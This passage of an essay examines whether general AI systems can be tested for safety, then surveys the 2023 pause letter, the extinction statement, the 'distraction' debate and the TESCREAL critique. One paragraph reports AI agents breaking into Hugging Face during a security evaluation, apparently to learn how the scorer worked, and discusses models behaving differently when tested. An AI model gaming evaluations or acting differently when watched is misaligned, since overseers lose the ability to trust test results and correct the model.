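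Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as crushed glass, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts. Galactica is not a very good example of a system that nobody could test, because summarising a paper is a definite task and Meta could have checked the summaries. Users found the problem in three days by trying it.

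### Operational design domains

For this part of the argument, Gebru and Torres cite Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who, according to TIME's *Heidy Khlaaf*, had worked on evaluating software for nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrowed a concept from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car's domain might be highways in clear weather. Evidence that it drives safely there doesn't show that it would drive safely on city streets in snow.

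Khlaaf proposes something similar for AI in general. Her description of a domain covers the application, the people involved (including those whose data the system uses), the parts of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. An assessor looks for hazards in each category and rates each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. A chatbot that books hospital appointments would get a different assessment from one that suggests drug doses, even if both used the same model.

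Khlaaf argues that evaluating a general model without a defined domain is "intractable" because it has so many possible applications and risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. *ToB NTIA Comments*, a submission to the American government from Trail of Bits, the security firm where she worked, similarly argues that audits have a meaningful effect only when they assess claims that a developer has already specified.

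She also distinguishes safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and goals. To a safety engineer, a system that does exactly what its designers intended can still hurt people, so even a perfectly obedient AGI would need a separate safety assessment.

But Khlaaf's conclusion is weaker than the one Gebru and Torres draw. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, and thinks it would be unproductive to assume that engineers must first work out how to evaluate such models for every conceivable task. On her view, a company could build a very general model and deploy it in one domain at a time, as long as it did the assessments. Her argument therefore opposes releasing a system for everything at once, but it opposes building one only if the system would be dangerous before release, which is closer to what the pause advocates say.

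Testing is still hard once a domain has been stated. The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to show that they have covered an AI component's whole domain, with no critical gaps. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, say this is hard to do with existing methods. If a domain has 20 conditions and each can take ten values, there are 10^20 combinations to cover.

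### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer builds a classifier to find tumours in chest scans. It runs the classifier on 10,000 scans that contain a tumour, and the classifier finds every one. Let p be the true share of tumours that it misses. If the scans are independent of one another, the chance of a perfect result on n of them is

(1 − p)^n.

If the system completes n scans without a miss, the developer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any miss rate p for which the chance of that result, (1 − p)^n, is below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 scans, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.03 per cent, or 300 in a million. To get that limit below one in a million, the developer would need about three million scans without a miss.

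The calculation is valid only if the scans are independent, so ten pictures of the same tumour do not count as ten cases. The scans must also resemble those that hospitals will feed in. Suppose 1 per cent of the hospitals' scans come from a type of scanner that was missing from the test. The test places no limit on the miss rate for those scans. In the worst case the classifier misses all of them, and the overall miss rate is just over 1 per cent, about 34 times the limit the developer worked out.

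*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a sepsis prediction program from Epic, a maker of hospital software. The program seemed highly accurate in internal tests but did much worse in hospitals.

Khlaaf also warns about the word "random", because hardware wears out more or less by chance, while software fails systematically as a result of its design. A classifier that misses tumours behind a pacemaker will probably miss them every time. The calculation can still work, because which patients turn up is a matter of chance, but a low average failure rate may hide that all the failures affect the same kind of patient.

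Despite all this, the scan classifier can be tested fairly well. A missed tumour is a clear error, and doctors can often confirm one later. The developer can list the types of scanners and patients covered by its tests, and a hospital can keep to that list.

Now suppose the developer runs 10,000 conversations with a general chatbot and finds nothing wrong. The formula gives the same 0.03 per cent, but it is much less clear what the number measures. A wrong date in a quiz answer and a wrong dose for a child would each count as one failure. Some answers, such as advice on leaving a marriage, have no agreed standard of correctness. People also change what they ask as they learn what a chatbot can do, so last year's conversations are a poor guide to next year's. And some users try to make the chatbot fail, so their conversations are nothing like a random sample.

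The developer can, however, sample from the conversations people are having with the chatbot, which gives it a population to draw from even though nobody stated a task. This would support a decent estimate of how often the chatbot goes wrong in ordinary recent use, for any failure that reviewers can recognise. The claim that nobody can test a general system at all is therefore too strong. Rare and serious failures remain a problem. With a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.03 per cent allows 300 failures daily, and it matters a lot what they are. Sampling real use also means that the public is already using the system before it is tested this way. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which applies Raji and colleagues' list of failures to general-purpose AI, similarly warns that some problems may appear only in realistic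 use and so escape prior testing.

### Computers, workers and safety cases

One reply is that computers are general too, and nobody wants to ban them. Engineers also test general-purpose software. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) lists operating systems, anti-tank missiles and radar jammers among the things the American armed services test, and advises that each test should suit the system.

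But an operating system's job can be described as running other programs correctly, and passing its tests doesn't show that any of those programs is safe. Engineers also know a good deal about ordinary software from how they wrote it, whereas Khlaaf points out that a machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

Human workers make a better comparison. Nobody can test a surgeon on everything she might do. Medical schools examine her on medicine, senior colleagues supervise her first operations, and she wouldn't lose her licence for giving bad tax advice. This looks much like an operational design domain, which suggests that a general system can be acceptable in a role that somebody has defined and checked. The comparison supports Khlaaf's position more than that of a company offering one chatbot for surgery, tax and everything else. People also have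 long experience of what passing an exam implies about a person. A model can pass the same exam and then fail at something any surgeon would find easy, and every copy of it will fail in the same way.

Developers also reply that they test for particular dangers, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This avoids much of the argument from scope, because the harm being tested for serves as the stated task. If a model does the dangerous thing in a test, that is good evidence of danger, but a failure to do it is weaker evidence of safety, since the testers may have prompted the model badly or overlooked a danger altogether. Khlaaf objects that lists of harms do not show how likely a harm is in a given application.

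Such tests can quickly become too easy to measure the limits of new models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR treated measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that point. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it cannot do something needs to know the upper limit of the model's abilities, but METR's test could establish only a lower limit for this model.

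Narrow tests also go wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests a clearly defined task, fixing real faults in existing software. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the figure does not describe the whole set. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. These findings are a reason to distrust benchmarks, but they only partly support the critics, because a well-scoped test was misleading for years, even though its clear scope also allowed the auditors to prove that it was.

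The most serious reply is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Besides test results, a developer might cite safeguards, such as that the model cannot reach the internet, that a filter blocks certain answers, or that a person approves every payment. Engineers in other fields routinely rely on such arguments because some conditions are impossible to test. In an old debate over missile-defence software, archived on Yarchive, one contributor pointed out that nobody had ever tested a nuclear warning system under nuclear attack, or flown an airliner in the most extreme turbulence imaginable.

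Safety does not always require testing on the actual task. An aircraft engineer can calculate what the worst turbulence would do to a wing without flying through it, but AI developers have no comparable method. Khlaaf says many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, including mathematical proofs of what a program will do, do not carry over to machine learning models. Safeguards need testing too, and the strongest ones, such as cutting off internet access or limiting the users, work by restricting what the system is for. A developer who adds enough of these restrictions has more or less written an operational design domain.

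Safety cases and test scores both become unreliable if a model can tell when someone is testing it. A scan classifier cannot recognise a test and behave better because of it, but the latest agents may be able to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. If a system behaves differently in tests than in use, even ten million clean test results are almost no evidence that it is safe to use. Giving it a narrower job would not solve this, because a hospital assistant built on such a model might also recognise the hospital's tests. The hospital would need checks that look exactly like ordinary work to the assistant, perhaps unannounced reviews by doctors of a random sample of its real answers.

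## 2023: The pause letter and the critics' answer

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers, much as the critics had, to show that a system was safe before building it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, rejected the letter within days, and the two sides have argued ever since about whether talk of extinction is a distraction.

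### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to include all the main developers and be open to public checks. It said governments should impose a pause if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, under outside audit, so that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months seems far too short for that, given how little even millions of tests without a failure can show about a general system.

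The signatories described a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, take all the jobs, and perhaps one day replace humanity. They did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide these questions. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

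The letter's proposals for governments were more conventional: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of very capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Signing did not imply a belief that AGI was close. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but also Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models can lead to AGI.

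The letter opened with the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. A footnote to that claim listed twelve works alphabetically, starting with "Stochastic Parrots" by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four had written about risks from language models, but they had argued that people mistakenly see intelligence in the models' output, so the footnote cited them in support of a premise they reject. The citation had some basis, since they had also warned about machine-written text and suggested watermarks.

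Mitchell had a practical objection too, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". A pause needs a limit that inspectors can check, such as the amount of computing used in training, and the letter did not give one. Mitchell also said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" and that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

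### The authors' answer

The DAIR Institute (2023) published a joint reply by the four authors on 31 March. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI systems were already causing. They listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies; the spread of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and pollutes the supply of information; and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, among them immigrants facing "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems.

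The critics' charge was a little unfair. The letter's signatories had asked about propaganda and jobs, and had called for audits and liability. But they had proposed nothing specific for the artists or the workers who filter output. The pause itself would not have helped either group, because it would have stopped only the training of models bigger than GPT-4, not the sale of existing ones.

The four researchers objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it exaggerates what the systems can do and makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text, so that they trust it too easily. They also objected that the phrase shifts responsibility. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. If a chatbot libels someone and everybody talks about what the chatbot "decided", they may forget the company that chose to release it.

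The second reason is the better one, and it holds even if AI systems are complex. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for it even though it acts on its own. A company could likewise be fully accountable for an agent that makes plans nobody foresaw, so someone can accept the critics' view of responsibility and still worry about losing control of such an agent. The first reason depends much more on the systems being weaker than they look.

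Instead of a pause, the critics wanted regulation to enforce transparency. They argued that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and that companies should document and disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted companies held responsible for what their products produce, and regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices. Their demands overlap with the letter's more than their tone suggests, since both groups wanted ways to identify synthetic media and wanted developers held responsible for the harm they cause.

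The signatories and their critics disagreed about what a pause would achieve. The signatories wrote that society needed time to "adapt" to AI. In their DAIR Institute reply, the critics rejected the idea that it was anyone's job to adapt to what a privileged few had decided to build. They wrote that the race towards larger models was a set of choices made for profit, and denied that the public's only choice was "how fast to run". A six-month delay would have left those choices with the same companies.

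They also criticized the letter's emphasis on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future. They objected to a footnote that listed eugenics, human cloning and two other examples as technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. The critics replied that eugenics had already done harm and was still practiced.

### The statement on extinction

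On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

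DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the statement's preamble, which explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the signatories wanted to "open up discussion". The statement was easy to sign because it proposed no pause and no law. An executive could agree with all of it and still start training a larger model.

Alex Hanna and Bender replied that summer in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused companies of using frightening language to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and called AI companies' voluntary promises to President Biden "toothless". They also objected to the research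 behind the warnings. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems unlike those in its training data, but nobody outside the company could check this because OpenAI would not describe the data.

The critics' last complaint was a good one, but their comparison of language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", toys that give random answers to questions, no longer fits now that such systems can solve research-level mathematics. Still, that ability does not make a wrongful arrest any less harmful.

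*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected more specific accusations from other researchers. Mark Riedl noted that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested it was really meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had said in the press release that governments should confront extinction while dealing with misinformation and misuse. The disagreement was about whether governments would manage to do both.

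### Three claims about distraction

To say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is to say that these harms get less of something than they would otherwise have had. People who say it may mean any of the following:

- **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, surveillance or job losses.
- **Money.** Governments, companies and foundations spend less on studying and reducing present harms.
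- **Law.** Legislators write rules for future systems instead of for those already in use.

Voters could worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a ministry spent its research budget on rogue AI, and funders could change their priorities without affecting any law. We therefore can't infer much about one claim from evidence about another.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument differently. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future systems. Their second premise is that these effects would distract people from present harms. They find little support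 for either premise. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer.)

They make a good case about investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. But that money went to AI companies. Even if fear did not attract it, fear may still have taken money away from research on bias.

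They also note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products, which makes it odd to suppose that AI executives exaggerate theirs for profit. A critic could answer that saying a program might take over the world makes it sound powerful and worth buying, while the risk of lung cancer does not make cigarettes more appealing. Bender still holds a similar view. In May 2026 she told the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

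### The test of public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

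Hoes and Gilardi assigned some people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

They then asked people in all three experiments about extinction-type risks, immediate harms and benefits: whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that the immediate harms were more likely, but rated the impact of the two about the same.

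The headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The number in brackets is a P value, roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so these P values include a correction for the number of tests.

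| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Most of the effects are increases, which is the opposite of distraction. The exception is the May result for impact, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The corrected P value was just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the June experiment did not reproduce the drop. June's uncorrected P value implies a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect, which excludes a drop as large as the one in May, so the May result was probably a fluke. Even so, the claim in the article's title is stronger than the one in its text, where Hoes and Gilardi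 say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

The experiments have other limits. Participants could give every risk a nine, whereas a voter or a regulator has to choose which risks to prioritize. Participants also read only a handful of headlines, once, a year after extinction had been widely covered in the news. Most of the control group had presumably heard about it already, which would make any effect of a few more headlines harder to detect. The control group also read nothing, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave another story off. If readers miss a story about wrongful arrests as a result, this comparison could not detect that kind of distraction.

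### Law and money

Policymakers continued to address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive, and he worried about the burden on the state's AI companies.

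Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, alluded to extinction in her 2023 State of the Union address. But the AI Act does not mention extinction, as CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, noted with relief. If anyone tried to use the statement to redirect the Act towards extinction, they had little success.

These examples rule out the strongest version of the claim about law, that attention to future risks keeps lawmakers from acting on present ones. They don't rule out a weaker version, because nobody knows how many more bills on discrimination would have passed if extinction had never come up. Lawfare published an argument for the opposite effect, that each kind of risk strengthens the case for regulating AI at every stage from design to later changes in use. This is plausible for audits and disclosure, but less so for measures such as a limit on computing power, which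 would do nothing about a biased program small enough to run on a laptop.

The critics have better evidence about what officials mean by "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, wrote that AI policy had increasingly focused on safety since the release of ChatGPT. He compared this with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety had meant things like narrow limits on data use, independent audits and preventing discrimination. In November 2023 the British government held an international AI Safety Summit that emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues say this was natural for an international meeting, as climate summits also concentrate on global warming rather than the loss of local habitats. They may well be right about the reason for the agenda, but they also concede that present harms were not at the top of it.

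The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. The review treats the survey results as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what has happened to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

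The evidence on money is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued grants to organisations that work on AI ethics, and search data showing steady or growing public interest. The analysis they rely on dates from 2023, and foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so it could have detected only an early and drastic effect. Britain put £100 million into a new Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, but this would support the distraction argument only if some of that money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. A team that thinks the main danger is biased data will spend its time cleaning datasets, which a team worried about extinction might consider useless.

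### Attempts to bring the camps together

Several researchers thought the quarrel was unnecessary. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe "AI ethics" and "AI safety" as overlapping communities whose tensions the letter made more visible. Bender objected to the word "schism", which journalists had been using, and called it ahistorical in a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished. Sætra and Danaher report that she also said people worried about existential risk were "not natural allies" of the critics and had ignored their earlier work.

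Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that only "a sociotechnical approach" could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint. Under their approach, researchers would study an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. For a program that detects benefit fraud, they would examine its error rate, whether anyone checks its accusations, and how a claimant can appeal. For a very capable agent, they would also consider whether the company has a commercial reason to release it early.

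*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports a similarly broad definition, under which researchers would judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits instead of treating bias or privacy as marginal. The investor Mike Solana opposed broadening the term. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, he accused people of deliberately confusing the survival of civilisation with how many women in headscarves appear in generated pictures. He picked an easy target when he could have compared extinction with wrongful arrests, but he had a point that a single word can hide large differences in what is at stake.

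In a November 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris included threats to individuals and communities under "AI safety", along with threats to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) still thought it unwise to build policy around safety. Someone who wants a legal right to contest a decision may not be satisfied with a promise that the system is safe.

Sætra and Danaher proposed that both camps use ordinary risk management. Their tentative matrix sorts risks by likelihood and impact. It lists extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as almost certain but lower in overall impact. They compare the situation to that of a chemical company, whose managers would normally work to prevent spills this year while also preparing for a future in which the whole business may be unsustainable. Managers can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone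 else or stop the activity that causes it, and the pause letter was a call for a temporary stop.

The matrix probably wouldn't settle much, though, because the camps disagree about what to enter in it. If extinction would kill eight billion people, a 1 per cent probability gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, which outweighs nearly everything else. At a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and any government should worry about biased software first. Nobody can tell from the record of past extinctions which figure is closer. Sætra and Danaher admit that such risks are extremely difficult to evaluate, and suspect that Bender, Gebru and Émile Torres would refuse to fill in the matrix because those three regard the other side's agenda as sinister. Sætra and Danaher think the two camps might still cooperate on a few policies, such as audits of algorithms and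 bans on military uses of AI.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the division between ordinary and existential harms. Most people who write about AI and extinction focus on what she calls decisive risk, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. These disruptions include harms the critics often raise, such as disinformation, surveillance, discrimination, cyberattacks and job losses.

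These harms can make one another worse, even if no AI system is superintelligent or has goals of its own. Suppose that synthetic media have made people distrust the news, automation has put many of them out of work, and banks and power companies depend on similar AI systems. A cyberattack that a society without these problems would survive might then bring down the banks and the electricity supply together, at a time when people don't trust the government's instructions.

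Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. The pause letter cited their paper in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots", so its organisers could have used it to connect concerns about existing harms with concerns about existential risk.

If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also helps prevent extinction, and at least part of the disagreement disappears. But the critics may not welcome this argument, because it seems to make a wrongful arrest worth attention only if it is connected to the end of civilisation. Harms that hurt a few people badly without weakening society would still get the lowest priority.

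People on the other side have reasons to resist too. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes Kasirzadeh's gradual kind. A more substantial difficulty is that societies have recovered from wars, plagues and economic collapse, so anyone who predicts an unrecoverable collapse has to explain why this one would be different. Kasirzadeh discusses what setting a threshold for critical social harms would involve, but she does not set one, so there is no clear way to tell whether a society is getting close.

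## 2023–2026: Where the goal of AGI comes from and whom it serves

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the people who fear AGI and the people racing to build it share most of their assumptions. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the goal of AGI through seven modern movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rely less on history and ask who gains money and power when the public believes AGI is coming.

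### The seven movements

Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for the news site Truthdig when the two of them coined the acronym, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism, a libertarian kind of transhumanism, organised from 1988, whose followers expected intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit.
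- Singularitarianism, the belief that AI will soon start improving itself so fast that human history breaks in two.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form is the hope that people will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism, a community around the blog LessWrong whose members try to reason better and worry a great deal about AI. (It has little to do with Descartes.)
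- Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism, the concern for the distant future that the critics had objected to in the pause letter. On a strong version, people's effects on that future matter more than nearly anything happening today.

Some of the TESCREAL labels overlap. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism. A few people fit most of the labels. Globaia lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an active Extropian in the 1990s, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association and a founder of longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky was also an Extropian, and he founded both LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

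### Eugenics, people and money

The word "eugenics" literally means "good birth". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) says this sounds like a suitable goal for any parent, although the word also recalls forced sterilisation and the mass murders of Nazi Germany.

Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal summarises. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children, and tried to stop those they considered unfit from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters usually leave the choice to individuals instead of the state, and they deny sharing the earlier movement's prejudices, a claim Gebru and Torres doubt. The historian Diane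 Paul raised a related worry in 2007. She observed that if "eugenics" just means coercion, enthusiasts for new reproductive technologies can say that what they support isn't eugenics, or is a harmless kind.

How far the eugenics label fits depends on what was wrong with eugenics. Gebru and Torres mostly object to the ranking of people by inherited traits. If that ranking was part of the wrong, a couple who choose among their own embryos may repeat some of it, though they do nothing like sterilising someone against her will.

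They offer several pieces of evidence that it survived. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 1996 leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that journalists would call them racists. In 2002 Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures" in a list of existential risks that also contained nuclear war. The phrase refers to the fear that less intelligent people will have more children and so lower the intelligence of the population. (He thought that other developments would make the issue irrelevant long before it had any effect.)

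The most recent example, and probably the most telling, comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist. She described PELTIV, a metric that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people. Candidates needed an IQ above 120 to earn points for it, and lost points for an IQ of 100. People who worked on AI scored higher than those who worked on poverty or climate change. The Centre only tested the metric, and used it to assess people rather than to design software, but the test shows that an organisation in the movement considered measuring people's value to it partly by IQ.

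The seven movements are connected to AGI through people and money. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", was a cosmist who wrote that he wanted to create "transhuman AGI". The investor Peter Thiel, who funded Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founders through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010 and became one of their first backers. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Gebru and Torres also name Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, and say that such billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements.

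Some of this money was meant to make AGI safer rather than to speed up its development. Open Philanthropy hoped its grant would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Gebru and Torres think this difference matters little, because a laboratory can benefit from the money and the good reputation that comes with it while continuing to build AGI.

### What the history can prove

According to DAIR's page on the paper, the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. In this account, racism, contempt for disabled people and similar attitudes therefore remain widespread among those who pursue AGI, and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

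Good ideas can come from terrible people. Galton introduced correlation and regression, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, did more than anyone to popularise the P values that Hoes and Gilardi used when they tested whether news about extinction distracts people. Nobody rejects a drug trial because of who invented its statistics. For the history to count against AGI, Gebru and Torres have to show that the old values still affect what people decide to build.

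Gebru and Torres have decent evidence that the attitudes survived in parts of these movements, but much less that the attitudes shaped any particular system. Stronger evidence would be something like an internal document showing that a company chose its training data or tests because of beliefs about inherited intelligence. Instead, they point to the harms that current systems do, such as biased output and the use of resources that marginalised people need. These harms are real, but they have simpler explanations. A model trained on pages linked on Reddit will reproduce the views of Reddit users. Michigan's fraud detector ruined people's finances, although nobody built it as a step towards AGI.

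The idea of intelligence links eugenics to AGI somewhat better. First-wave eugenicists treated intelligence as a quantity that some people have more of, and much talk about AGI puts people and machines on the same sort of scale. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One can reasonably object that this definition gives little weight to looking after one's own children or sitting with a dying friend. But it measures paid work, not IQ, and a company's interest in paid work is easy to explain without Galton's eugenics.

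Longtermism supplies a more direct way for old ideas to affect present decisions. Suppose that N people could live in the future if humanity survives, and that some action raises the chance of survival by Δp. On a simple expected-value calculation, the action is worth

N × Δp

lives. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people, meaning minds that run as computer simulations. With that value of N, raising the chance of survival by one part in 10^40 is worth 10^18 lives, which is more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. Nearly any harm to living people looks small by comparison. Gebru and Torres quote Bostrom's remark that from this perspective even a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind".

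This is a serious objection to the calculation, and would be just as serious if eugenics had never existed. It explains the race to build AGI less well. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on these assumptions, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the colonisation of space by more than ten million years. Somebody who took the arithmetic literally and thought AGI dangerous would build it extremely slowly. Yet in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres says the movement's philosophy implies that humanity must build AGI as fast as possible while making sure its builders can control it.

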